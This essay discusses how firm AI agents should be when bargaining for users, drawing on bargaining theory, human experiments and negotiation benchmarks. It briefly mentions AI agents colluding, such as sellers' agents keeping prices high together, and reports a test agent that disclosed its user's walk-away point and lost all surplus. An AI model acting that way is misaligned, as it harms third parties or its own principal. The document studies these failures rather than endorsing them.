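# How firm AI agents should be when they bargain for someone else

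## What firmness is and what it trades off

Estate agents, lawyers, trade-union officials and diplomats have long practised delegated bargaining, which means negotiating for someone else. An AI agent built on a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) can now read an offer, write a counter-offer in ordinary language and, if its user allows, close the deal. How hard such an agent should push is a design decision. An agent that gives way too easily gets its user poor terms, and one that holds out too long loses deals the user wanted. Developers make this decision, knowingly or not, whenever they choose which negotiating behaviour a test will score highly.

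### The parts of a negotiation

Ana is selling a used bicycle. A shop has offered her 200 dollars, and she asks an AI agent to find a better price. The agent finds Ben, who would pay up to 300 dollars.

Ana is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom an agent bargains. Her agent is the *delegate*, a term that covers both human and AI agents. Ben is the *counterpart*, as is any delegate he sends. A *walk-away point*, which economists usually call a reservation price or reservation value, is the worst terms someone would accept rather than have no deal. Ana's is 200, because the shop will pay that much, and Ben's is 300.

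Any price between 200 and 300 leaves both of them better off than no deal, so a *feasible deal* exists. If they settle at 260, Ana's *surplus*, her gain measured from her walk-away point, is 60, and Ben's is 40. *Joint welfare* is the sum of the two, here 100. At a price of 220 Ana gains 20 and Ben gains 80, and the sum is still 100. Within the feasible range, then, the price only settles who gets what. The total changes when they fail to agree: an *impasse*, meaning talks that end without a deal, takes it from 100 to nothing. (Joint welfare covers the two sides only. When a pay dispute stops the buses, the passengers' loss needs a separate account.)

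An impasse is sometimes the right result. If Ben would pay no more than 150 dollars, no price suits both of them, and a delegate that sold to him anyway would leave Ana 50 dollars worse off than if she had taken the shop's offer. So the share of talks that end in a deal is a poor measure of a delegate unless we also know how many of the talks could have ended in a deal that suited both sides.

Usually neither side knows the other's walk-away point, and a delegate that reveals its own can lose the whole surplus. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for agents that bargain on behalf of individual users, tested this with a rule-based agent that had bargained well. The agent's strategy stayed the same except for one added sentence telling the counterpart the user's walk-away point. Every agreement was then exactly at that limit, leaving the user no surplus.

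### Firmness and rigidity

*Firmness* is how much a delegate demands and how slowly it gives ground. These can vary independently. Ana's delegate might open at $290 and drop $30 a round, or open at $250 and drop $5. Researchers who test language models therefore tend to measure them separately. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) records how extreme an agent's opening offer is and the size of its average concession. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines a concession rate, the fraction of the remaining surplus an agent gives up each round.

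In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for negotiating agents, the default counterpart is a simulated buyer that closes about 26% of the remaining distance to its walk-away point with each counter-offer. About 55% of the original gap is left after two counter-offers and 41% after three. If Ben opened at 200 and conceded at this pace, his next offers would be about 226, 245 and 259. His concessions would shrink each time, and a seller who accepted early would miss a good part of what he was willing to pay.

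The two parts of firmness, a high opening demand and slow concession, may also have different downsides. In the bilateral-trade tests, OpenAI's o3 tended to start with a high demand and then concede enough to close, and it got a large share of the surplus while closing a high rate of deals. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, when it played the seller, gave up a comparatively small 43% of the remaining surplus per round. It took 72.6% of the available surplus in the deals it closed, but it had the lowest deal rate of any seller, 91.7%. The tests covered only a handful of models, which differ in many other ways, so the results do not establish that slow concession caused the lost deals.

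*Rigidity* is firmness that does not respond to new information or to the counterpart's concessions. Suppose Ana's delegate is asking 280 and Ben raises his offer from 220 to 265. A firm delegate might refuse because another buyer has just offered 275, while a rigid one would refuse because it always repeats its price. They behave differently only when the facts change. If the other buyer drops out or Ben points out a crack in the frame, the firm delegate lowers its price and the rigid one keeps asking 280. A test that runs each negotiation once, under one set of facts, will have trouble telling them apart.

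*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* tested several simple rule-based agents. An agent that accepted the first offer breached its duty of loyalty to the user in 99% of scenarios. When a "hardball" agent never conceded, the counterpart walked away in 97% of scenarios, and the agent reached what the benchmark counts as faithful success in only 13%, mostly cases in which walking away was correct. Agents that conceded on a fixed schedule, without sharing evidence or escalating, succeeded in 15% of scenarios with steps of 10% and in 13% with steps of 30%, so tripling the size of the concession made almost no difference.

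One agent shared non-sensitive evidence, kept private information private, escalated when told an offer was final, and checked with the user before accepting a borderline deal. It succeeded 92% of the time. The designers wrote it knowing how they had generated the scenarios, and they treat its score as an upper reference. The gap is probably also partly due to scenarios they built to reward evidence and escalation. Even so, conceding on a fixed schedule is a kind of rigidity, and in this benchmark it did about as badly as conceding nothing.

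Rigidity does not always fail, however. In *TERMS-Bench*, the counterpart's stance determines how fast it concedes and whether it rewards or exploits the delegate's rigidity and recent concessions. A rigid delegate can therefore do well against one simulated buyer and badly against another.

### A seller who names one price

A simple sale shows what is lost when a seller is firm, and who loses it. The seller's delegate names one final price, which the buyer either accepts or rejects. The item is worth 0 to the seller. Its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the buyer knows it. Because nobody makes concessions, the price alone measures the delegate's firmness.

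A buyer accepts when the item is worth at least the price to them, which happens 70% of the time at a price of 30. The seller's expected gain, or average gain over many such offers, is the price times the chance of a sale, which is 30 × 0.7 = 21. Expected joint welfare is the chance of a sale times the item's average value to those who buy. The lecture notes *Posted-Price Mechanisms* give this formula for a single buyer. Buyers who accept a price of 30 have values between 30 and 100, which average 65, so expected joint welfare is 0.7 × 65 = 45.5.

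| Final price | Chance of a deal | Seller's expected gain | Expected joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 50 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 | 45.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 | 25.5 |

For any price *p*, the seller's expected gain is *p*(100 − *p*)/100, expected joint welfare is 50 − *p*²/200, and the buyer's expected gain is joint welfare minus the seller's gain. *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Roughgarden, 2016) uses the same example on a scale from 0 to 1, where the seller's best single price is 1/2 and earns 1/4 on average. On the table's scale, that is a price of 50 and an average gain of 25.

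Extra firmness hurts both sides once the price is above 50. Raising the price from 50 to 70 costs the seller 4 on average, because the lost sales outweigh the higher price, and it costs the buyer 8. A seller who cares only about money should not want a delegate to do this.

Below a price of 50, raising the price helps the seller, who is the principal, and hurts the buyer. Going from 0 to 50 gives the seller 25 and takes 37.5 from the buyer. The 12.5 difference is the value of the sales that no longer happen. Firmness in this range therefore moves value from the buyer to the principal and destroys some of it. Whether a delegate *should* do this depends on what it owes the buyer, and these figures don't measure that.

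The seller's gain is nearly flat around a price of 50, while joint welfare falls faster the higher the price goes. At a price of 25, halfway to the seller's best price, the seller already earns 18.75, three quarters of the maximum, and joint welfare has fallen by only 3.125, a quarter of the loss at 50. A delegate that pushes the price up the last few steps to 50 therefore costs the buyer a lot and earns the seller very little. Roughgarden describes a 2008 field experiment at Yahoo that showed a similar effect on revenue. Yahoo ran auctions for advertising slots beside search results with a minimum bid of 10 cents, well below the theoretical optimum for many search terms. It moved the minimum only halfway to the optimum, and revenue rose by several per cent. According to Roughgarden, the halfway change accounts for most of the revenue increase available, in theory and in the data.

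The best price in the table also depends on what a test measures. Prices of 30 and 70 both earn the principal 21, but joint welfare is 45.5 at 30 and 25.5 at 70. Of the four prices, 70 is best if the test measures only the terms of closed deals, and 0 is best if it counts deals, even though the seller then gives the item away.

The trade-off exists because the seller does not know the buyer's value. As Roughgarden points out, a seller who knew it would charge exactly that value. Every sale would go through, and the seller would get the entire joint welfare of 50. This kind of private information also makes some impasses unavoidable in real negotiations.

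Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, showed that a seller who meets buyers one at a time does best with a single take-it-or-leave-it price, provided the seller can make a *commitment*, a step that makes it costly or impossible to concede later. Haggling might let the seller charge eager buyers a high opening price and sell to others at a lower one, but it also gives buyers a reason to refuse the opening price. Suppose the seller in the example asks 70 and, after a refusal, offers 30 with one chance in five. A buyer who values the item at 75 gains 5 by accepting. Refusing gives a one-in-five chance of gaining 45, which is worth 9 on average, so the buyer refuses. Only buyers with values of 80 or more accept the opening price, and the seller earns 17 on average, less than from a fixed price of either 70 or 30.

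This result has two limits that matter for delegates. First, Riley and Zeckhauser assumed that buyers are indifferent to risk. In *When to Haggle*, Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser (2001) found that with risk-averse buyers the seller can do better by sometimes making a second offer, since a buyer who dislikes gambling is less willing to refuse the opening price in the hope of a lower one. Second, the proof requires buyers to believe the seller's commitment. Riley and Zeckhauser remark that the ideal for a vendor who can get away with it is to claim that prices are fixed and then bend when a sale would otherwise be lost, as some antique dealers do.

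The figure of 50 is also specific to this example. If the item were worth 40 to the seller, the best final price would be 70, and there would be no feasible deal to lose with two in five buyers. A price of 70 is too firm for a seller with no other use for the item but right for one who values it at 40, so someone who saw only the price could not tell whether the seller was being too firm.

### Why the question is practical now

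Companies have begun to test agents that trade for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings, and in its *Project Swap* (2026) they haggled over employees' books. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect people to hire AI agents for the reasons they hire human ones: the agent's time is cheaper, it is better at the task, or the principal wants to stay anonymous. They expect the practice to spread first in markets where people already pay intermediaries, such as housing and job search. Selling a house is among the simpler cases, because the owner mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. Even then, an agent cannot choose how firm to be until it knows how much lower a price the owner would accept for a faster sale.

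There are five broad views about what tests of such agents should reward. The first would reward firmness, because a delegate owes its principal the best terms it can get, which in the table means a price of 50. The second would reward agreement, because every feasible deal that fails is a loss to both sides, and would accept a price below 50 to save some of those deals. On the third view, the delegate should be firm about what its principal needs but flexible about the terms, so a buyer who objects to the price might pay later or take the item without delivery. The fourth view is that no level of firmness is right in general, and the delegate should adjust it to the situation, including the deadline and the counterpart. The fifth leaves the choice to the principal, who would set a *mandate*, the limits on what the delegate may agree to, and judge the delegate by whether it kept to them.

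## The case for rewarding firmness

People who would reward firmness in AI agents start from an ordinary idea of loyalty. A lawyer who settles a claim for less than it would fetch, because a quick settlement is better for everyone overall, has given away the client's money. They argue that Ana's agent likewise owes its effort to Ana, since Ben can look after himself or send a delegate of his own.

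Loyalty alone does not show that firmness gets Ana better terms, so the view also relies on a tradition in bargaining theory that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling.

### Winning by being unable to concede

Suppose Ana is selling something to Ben. She would accept as little as $200, he would pay as much as $300, and each knows the other's limit. Whatever price above $200 Ana names, Ben knows she would take a little less rather than lose the sale. Ana likewise knows that Ben would raise any offer below $300 a little rather than lose the deal. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956; later chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960), Schelling argued that such talks end when one side concedes because it expects the other not to. A negotiator therefore gains by making himself unable to concede and making sure the other side knows it.

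His main example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer merely claims that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, she can only take $16,000 or keep the house, so she will sell if $16,000 beats her alternative.

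The seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it and threatening to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave him with nothing. This kind of commitment moves the bargaining to someone else, and it works only if that person is hard to reach or has no reason to give in.

Delegates offer a simpler method. Schelling's buyer could be an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and not a cent more, and whose board cannot meet again for several months. The agent may be perfectly reasonable, but it has nothing to concede with. A delegate may also have incentives of its own that make it tougher than its principal. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has future claims to settle and a reputation to protect. Schelling describes union officials who persuade their members that management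 can afford $2 an hour, when they expect an offer of $1.60, so that they could not accept much less than $2 even if they wanted to. (Rules that require the members or a legislature to approve the final deal tie a negotiator's hands in a similar way.)

This argument implies that something close to rigidity is valuable, because a delegate that might be persuaded to give way, however good its judgement, has less bargaining power than one that visibly cannot be.

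### Protection against exploiters

Being unable to concede also protects a delegate from threats. In Schelling's example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one could threaten a punitive tariff on some other product. If the other country's negotiators have no authority to discuss other products, the first country has to save its threat for another occasion. Schelling also gives everyday examples. Some trucks carried signs warning that the driver could not control the alarm and lock, and a Yale rule barred instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it, which spared them much pleading from students.

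A fixed limit is useful for an AI agent that deals with strangers all day. If counterparts can get a discount by insisting or by inventing a rival offer, they will learn to do so, and a fixed limit removes that reward. This protection might grow over many deals if counterparts come to expect toughness, though that depends on what they can learn about the agent.

### Giving the delegate its own incentives

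Later economists turned Schelling's remarks about agents into a theory of *strategic delegation*, in which a principal deliberately gives its delegate goals that differ from its own. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990) studied games in which each side hires a delegate and everyone can see the contracts. They proved that any Pareto-optimal outcome (one where neither side can do better without hurting the other) can become the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices that no side would want to change on its own.

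For example, Ana pays her delegate a commission only if the bicycle sells for at least 260, and Ben pays his only if it sells for 260 or less. At 260 both delegates earn their commission, and at any other price one of them earns nothing and has no reason to sign. If Ana raised her threshold to 280, no price would satisfy both delegates and she would lose the sale, so she has no reason to raise it. Ben would likewise lose the purchase if he lowered his.

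Thresholds of 210 or 290 would hold just as well. The theorem therefore supports delegates with firm limits, but not greedy ones in particular, since a firm limit can sustain an even split as easily as a lopsided one. It also assumes that each side can see the other's contract.

### Instructions nobody can see

That assumption matters. Katz (1991) argued that contracts the other side cannot observe have no commitment value. Suppose Ana tells Ben that her agent cannot go below 280. If Ben cannot check, Ana loses nothing by privately letting the agent accept 220 if he holds out. Ben can work this out, so he ignores the claim.

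Laboratory experiments with people suggest that hidden delegation can even backfire. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested it in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a split of some money and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. When the responder used a delegate whom the proposer could not observe, the responder's share fell, because proposers thought the delegate was more willing to accept a tough offer. According to the summary of the experiment in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), delegates with visible incentives helped whichever side sent them.

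An AI agent meets this condition poorly unless someone designs it to. Ben usually cannot read the instructions Ana has given her agent, and he knows she could rewrite them in a few seconds. Schelling's board of directors was useful because it could not change its instructions that quickly.

Developers can easily confuse disclosing a commitment with disclosing a walk-away point, but the two have opposite effects. In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, disclosing the walk-away point cost the agent's user the entire surplus. If Ana's agent reveals that the shop will pay 200, Ben offers 200. If it proves that it has no authority to sell below 280, Ben has to pay at least 280 or give up the deal. The commitment gives Ana bargaining power only if her agent can prove it.

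### When both sides are firm

Schelling also saw that the tactic can prevent a deal when both sides use it. He imagined two people bargaining by letter, where each letter binds its writer when signed but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If both sign before hearing from the other, they may commit themselves to incompatible prices even though a deal was feasible.

A small game shows how often this might happen. Two delegates divide 100 points, and before bargaining each chooses to be firm or flexible without seeing the other's choice. If both are flexible, they get 50 each. If only one is firm, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both are firm, they fail to agree and get nothing.

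The case for firmness is very strong if the counterpart can see in advance whether the delegate is firm or flexible. Against a flexible delegate, the counterpart will be firm, because that gets it 70 points instead of 50, and the delegate ends up with 30. If the delegate is firm, the counterpart will give way, because 30 points is better than nothing. The firm delegate then gets 70 points, 40 more than the flexible one.

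When the choices are hidden, the result depends on the share of counterparts that are firm, *p*. A firm delegate gets 70 whenever its counterpart is flexible, so on average it earns 70(1 − *p*). A flexible delegate earns 30*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 − 20*p*.

| Share of firm counterparts | Firm delegate earns | Flexible delegate earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 50 |
| 20% | 56 | 46 |
| 40% | 42 | 42 |
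| 60% | 28 | 38 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 |

The two are equal when *p* is 0.4. Below that share firmness pays, which draws more delegates into it, and above it flexibility pays. In the symmetric equilibrium, then, each delegate is firm 40% of the time. Both are firm in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of talks, and those talks fail even though every one of them had a feasible deal. Each side expects 42 points, 8 fewer than if both were always flexible. (The game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one side is always firm and the other always gives way. Nothing is lost in those, but the two sides must somehow agree on who plays which part.)

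The outcome also depends on how much firm delegates demand. If a firm delegate asks for 60 instead of 70, the equilibrium share of firm delegates falls to 20%, only 4% of talks fail, and each side expects 48 points. If it asks for 90, the share rises to 80%, 64% of talks fail, and each side expects just 18 points. Giving way to a demand for 90 earns only 10 points, so a delegate loses little by being firm as well.

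More elaborate models reach the same kind of result. In Crawford's 1982 model, each side announces a demand and only afterwards learns, privately, how much it would lose by backing down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), when large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium of the model involves some chance of disagreement. This happens even though backing down is then usually easy, because a side that asks for too much will rarely run into another side that is also stuck, so overreaching is a good gamble for both.

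Ellingsen and Miettinen found a more severe version of the problem in 2008. In their model, each side can pay a small cost to attempt a binding commitment, which succeeds with some probability *q* below 1. Both sides then try to commit to the whole surplus, and they end in conflict whenever both succeed, which happens with probability *q*². If attempts succeed 40% of the time, 16% of talks again end in conflict. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* explains that the result applies when the parties can attempt commitments only before the negotiation begins.

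If commitments wear off, the failure to agree may be only temporary. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments lapse at random and allow uncommitted negotiators to make new ones. The two sides start with incompatible demands and agree only when one side's commitment lapses, and the delay makes the deal worth less to both. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms.

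### What people do in experiments

Face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory, yet it often seems to break down outside it. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) proposed that this is because real-life bargaining is usually done by agents. When they had agents bargain in place of principals, inefficiency, meaning gains that the parties failed to realise, rose substantially. This finding is a difficulty for the view that delegates should be firmer still.

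Hiring a delegate does not always lead to firmer bargaining, however. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (2015), Choy, Hamman and colleagues had principals hire agents from a competitive market to make offers in a variant of the ultimatum game. The agents offered significantly more than principals who made their own proposals. Earlier studies had found the opposite, and after comparing the results, Choy and colleagues concluded that the structure of the agents' contracts and the responder's power to reject can both affect the outcome.

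Principals also seem less keen on aggressive delegates than theory predicts. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners of two competing firms chose how to pay their managers. One contract rewarded profit alone, and the other added a bonus for sales, which in theory commits the manager to compete harder and makes the rival hold back. Owners rarely chose the bonus, and they had good reason. When only one firm offered it, the managers did not respond as predicted, and competing harder helps little if the other side doesn't yield.

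The newest test supports Schelling more than earlier ones did. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Jena play 16 rounds of dividing 12 euros, with a different partner each time. In the basic ultimatum game, the responder set a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer could not see. In a second version the responder announced a binding minimum first, and in a third both players could bind themselves at the same time. If they reached no deal, the proposer kept 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

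In theory the responder should commit to 10 euros, leaving the proposer the 2 she would get anyway, but nobody did. Commitments averaged about 6.4 euros and clustered around the equal split, and responders' demands clustered there even more tightly when both players could commit. Commitment reduced deadlock here, although the theory treats it as a source of deadlock. In late rounds the players realised almost all the available gains in both commitment games, but still lost a significant part in the plain ultimatum game.

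Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the restraint. The conditions also helped a good deal, because everybody knew how much money was at stake and no one could doubt or revoke a commitment. Neither condition holds when a delegate sells a bicycle to a stranger.

### What the firm side can answer

Someone who wants evaluations to reward firmness can concede most of this and still defend part of their position. Much of the damage in these models comes from commitments that are hidden, uncertain or made simultaneously. In models by Muthoo and others, when both sides know exactly how much the other would lose by backing down, the outcome is efficient and commitment affects only who gets what. A developer could therefore aim for agents whose limits a counterpart can verify before making its own commitments.

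The holders can also drop the extreme demands. In the game above, asking for 60 loses far fewer deals than asking for 90. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2024) gives a further reason for moderation. In its model, how well a party can commit depends on the demands, because backing down lowers a party's payoff. A modest demand leaves the opponent more room to retreat than an extreme one does, which weakens the opponent's commitment. This still supports being firm, but on demands the other side can accept.

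The case for firmness is weaker when one company's agent works for both Ana and Ben. If every delegate is firm with probability *x*, each side's average is 50(1 − *x*²), which is highest when *x* is zero. Any single principal gains from a firmer agent as long as few others have one, but a developer that gives every customer the firmer agent makes them all worse off. A benchmark that tests agents only against flexible counterparts would miss this, because firm agents would score 70 points on it even though they earn nothing against each other.

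Schelling warned that a negotiator may commit to a position beyond what the other side can concede, and AI agents cannot fully avoid this problem. If Ana's agent binds itself to 280 and the buyer's true limit is 270, Ana and the buyer lose a feasible deal, and both would then like to undo the commitment. The agent could keep a way out, but if buyers can see it, the commitment is weaker against those who could have paid 280. This kind of mistake is far more serious in a military crisis, where failure may mean war, than in a sale.

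Schelling limited his case for firmness to situations in which more for one side means less for the other. He set aside the part of bargaining that looks for changes both sides would like. His example of such a change was an insurer that might save money, and please a customer, by paying cash instead of repairing the car. An agent with irrevocable instructions to bargain over the repair could hold out for an excellent price on it and never find the cheaper cash settlement.

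## The case for rewarding agreement

Suppose Ben has offered 240 dollars for the bicycle and Ana's delegate thinks it can get 260. Accepting gives Ana a surplus of 40. Holding out gives her 60 if it works and nothing if Ben leaves, so for her the risk is worth taking only if the chance of losing him is below one in three. But joint welfare is 100 at either price, so if Ben's gain counts as much as Ana's, the delegate has no reason to risk losing the sale.

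People who would reward agreement want evaluations to start from joint welfare. They think a delegate's first job is to find and close deals that leave both sides better off, and that how the sides split the gain comes second. They still count a deal that leaves either side below its walk-away point as a failure.

They can also answer the charge of disloyalty by pointing out that most people both buy and sell. In the earlier final-price example, someone who is equally often buyer and seller averages 18.75 if every seller's delegate asks 50, and about 23.4 if every one asks 25. A delegate that cares about all of its principal's dealings might therefore prefer the custom of asking for less, provided other delegates keep to it. This argument carries little weight for a landlord, who is on the same side of nearly every negotiation.

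### Cooperation as a design goal

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) proposed a field of AI research on cooperation problems, which it defined as problems where agents look for ways to jointly improve their welfare. It identifies understanding, communication, cooperative commitments and cooperative institutions as capabilities agents need for this. For an agent selling Ben a bicycle, these might mean judging what he can afford, telling him truthfully about a worn chain, promising to hold the bicycle until Friday, and using a marketplace that keeps his money until the bicycle arrives.

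Schelling described commitment as a way for a party to stop itself from conceding. A cooperative commitment instead binds a party to keep its word, so that the other side can safely deal with it. The other side must be able to check both kinds, so a developer who gives agents a reliable way to prove they will keep their promises may also give them a reliable way to prove they won't concede.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. When two firm delegates lose a feasible deal, that is a small case of conflict. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, as when sellers' agents keep prices high together, so even researchers who want more cooperation do not welcome every agreement.

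None of this establishes that a more agreeable delegate serves its principal well. The evidence on that comes mostly from people.

### Small steps, announced in advance

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), a method for one side to begin making concessions without giving everything away. He was writing about the arms race, in which each government did nothing and waited for the other to concede, according to a summary of his argument in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987).

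One side publicly announces a concession, invites the other to reciprocate, and then makes the concession. Each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe but large enough to convince an adversary that something has changed, as Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). If the other side makes a comparable concession, the first side takes a bigger step. If it doesn't respond, the first side keeps taking modest steps for a considerable time, because a suspicious opponent may need to see several before it believes they are sincere.

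Ana's delegate could do something similar. It is asking 290 and Ben has offered 220. It cuts its price by 5, tells Ben this is to get the talks moving, and asks him to move as well. Ben goes up by 10, to 230. The delegate cuts by 15, to 270, and when Ben goes up by another 20, to 250, it accepts. If Ben had stayed at 220, the delegate could have made three more cuts of 5 and stopped, having given up 20 dollars.

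The best-known trial came in June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days negotiators had agreed on a hotline between the two capitals. By autumn the thaw had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought the steps had worked too well. The Soviet government had begun to offer its own initiatives, and Washington had to answer them or spoil the new mood.

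It is unclear how closely Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and the arms-control researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers include a copy, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Both governments had also just come through the Cuban missile crisis and had their own reasons to ease tensions. We can't infer from one episode how often announced concessions draw a reply.

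Bidgood also cites another scholar, Wheeler, who objects that a partner that answers small steps honestly may cheat on larger ones, because the temptation grows with the stakes. Osgood seems to have seen this danger, since his 1980 version of the method put much more weight on protecting the side that moves first.

A government can reverse a step by resuming testing, but a delegate that has offered a bicycle for 270 will struggle to get the price back to 290. An expiry time on each concession could help, if the buyer believes the delegate will enforce it.

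### What hard and soft bargaining earn

*Being tough or being nice* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled 34 studies of people bargaining over a fixed amount. It compared hardline bargaining, which is much the same as firmness, with softline bargaining, which uses concessions to get concessions in return. Hard bargainers did better financially (135 measured effects), while soft bargainers did better on socioemotional results such as satisfaction and the relationship (30 effects).

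The result counts against the agreement view, though how much depends on the setting. Hard bargainers earned most when the two sides could see each other, when the opponent was male, when they were told to maximise their own result, and when they knew the range of prices both sides would accept. An agent that haggles with strangers by text cannot be seen and rarely knows that range, although its user may well have told it to get the best price.

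Soft bargainers earned most when they accurately matched the other side's concessions. Hüffmeier and colleagues also expected soft bargaining to do better when an impasse was likely and costly, but it did not. This is a problem for people who favour agreement, because they most want a deal in those talks.

Another meta-analysis, *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, drew on 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the value of the agreement. But the correlation leaves out talks that ended without an agreement, including any that an extreme opening wrecked. The problem may be widespread. According to Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, negotiation researchers often leave impasses out of their analysis or write instructions that discourage them.

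Mertes and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to measure how often talks end without a deal. Each of 173 participants played a company buying a factory over an online chat. The buyer could build a new factory for 30 million euros and the seller had another offer of 12 million, so any price in between suited both. The seller was a researcher following a script, who opened at 31 million against the buyer's 11 million. Talks failed 14.0% of the time with buyers whose concessions the researcher matched in full, and 68.2% of the time with buyers who got back only a quarter of each concession.

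Two further groups got full matching in three of the six rounds and quarter concessions in the other three. About 30% of these talks failed, whether the generous rounds came first or last. Buyers who met the stingy rounds first rated the seller as more competitive, but they were no more likely to walk away. Buyers seem to have left more because of how little they got in total than because they found the seller rude.

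A rough calculation suggests that the hard seller also made less money. If the seller matches the buyer's concessions, their offers meet at 21 million, which is 9 million above the seller's alternative. With 86% of talks succeeding, the seller gains 7.7 million on average. If the seller returns only a quarter of each concession, the offers meet at 27 million, which is 15 million above its alternative, but only 31.8% of talks succeed and the average gain falls to 4.8 million. Even if the hard seller had taken the whole 18 million available in every deal it closed, it would have averaged only 5.7 million.

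The experiment probably exaggerates the gap. Each buyer received 15 euros whatever the outcome, so turning down a poor deal cost them nothing. Buyers with real money at stake might have given in to the hard seller more often.

### How people feel afterwards

Researchers use *subjective value* for how people feel about a negotiation. The Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Satisfaction* divides it into feelings about the result, oneself, the process and the relationship. Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, used surveys to follow people who had negotiated job offers. Those with higher subjective value after the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and jobs a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had won had no apparent effect on these outcomes.

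Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, also found a financial benefit. In a two-round negotiation, people who felt better after the first round got better results in the second, individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for first-round earnings. They were also keener to negotiate with the same counterpart again, while earning more in the first round made no difference to that. *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences* concludes that negotiators should care about their own and their counterparts' feelings.

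The job-offer study is weaker support for soft delegates than it looks. People who already liked an employer may have enjoyed both the negotiation and the job for that reason. Pay also matters apart from its effect on job satisfaction. In a survey of 149 employees, reported in strategy+business, those who negotiated their starting salary raised it by an average of $5,000 a year, and the most competitive negotiators gained the most.

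Ana was not there when her delegate bargained, so the delegate's manner mostly affects Ben's feelings. She has reason to care about his mood if he still has work to do for her. Hart and Schweitzer (2020), in *Getting to less*, give the example of a homeowner who haggles with a landscaper and so makes the landscaper less motivated to do the job well. Their finding is about negotiating itself, so it also counts against a long, friendly haggle. But if Ben just pays and rides away, Ana loses little by having annoyed him.

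### When the counterpart knows

If Ben knows that Ana's delegate will accept any deal above its walk-away point, he will offer little more than that, as he would if the delegate had disclosed the point. If he offers 201 and the delegate accepts, both sides are better off, and the delegate would get full marks on a test that counted only deals that benefit both sides.

A friendly manner may be enough to invite this. Jeong and colleagues compared warm buyers with tough ones, and as Advisory Board (2019) reports, the warm buyers gained nothing from it, either in money or in how much sellers enjoyed dealing with them. The researchers suggest that sellers saw friendly buyers as low in dominance and thought they could extract larger concessions. (Warm agents did better in MIT's tournament of AI negotiators, which Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, describes, though they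 still had to press their own interests.)

Supporters of agreement can reply that a delegate could match the other side's concessions, so that a counterpart who doesn't move gets none. But matching rewards absurd opening offers, because two sides that move at the same rate meet halfway between their opening offers. If Ana's delegate opens at $290 and Ben at $220, they settle at $255. If Ben opens at $120 instead, they settle at $205, and he gains $50.

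Refusing uneven offers some of the time would remove the counterpart's reward for demanding more than its fair share. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 points and the delegate regards an even split as fair. It accepts a demand for 70 points only 70% of the time, and a demand for 90 only 55% of the time. The counterpart then expects 49 points from the first demand and 49.5 from the second, compared with a certain 50 if it asks for half. A counterpart who sincerely believes that 70 is fair still gets a deal 70% of the time, whereas a delegate that refused every uneven offer would never accept that demand.

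This delegate deliberately gives up some feasible deals, so if it were scored only on how many it closes, it would rank below a delegate that accepts anything. It also needs to know roughly how much surplus there is to divide, and its counterparts need to know that it sometimes refuses offers.

### Talks that ought to fail

People are not good at walking away when no deal is feasible, for example if Ben would pay only 150 dollars. Mertes and colleagues describe an "agreement trap", identified by earlier researchers, in which even experienced negotiators often accept a deal that is worse for them than walking away. Negotiators do this partly because they are drawn to agreement and partly because they dislike an impasse. Training agents to close as many deals as possible could build the same habit into them.

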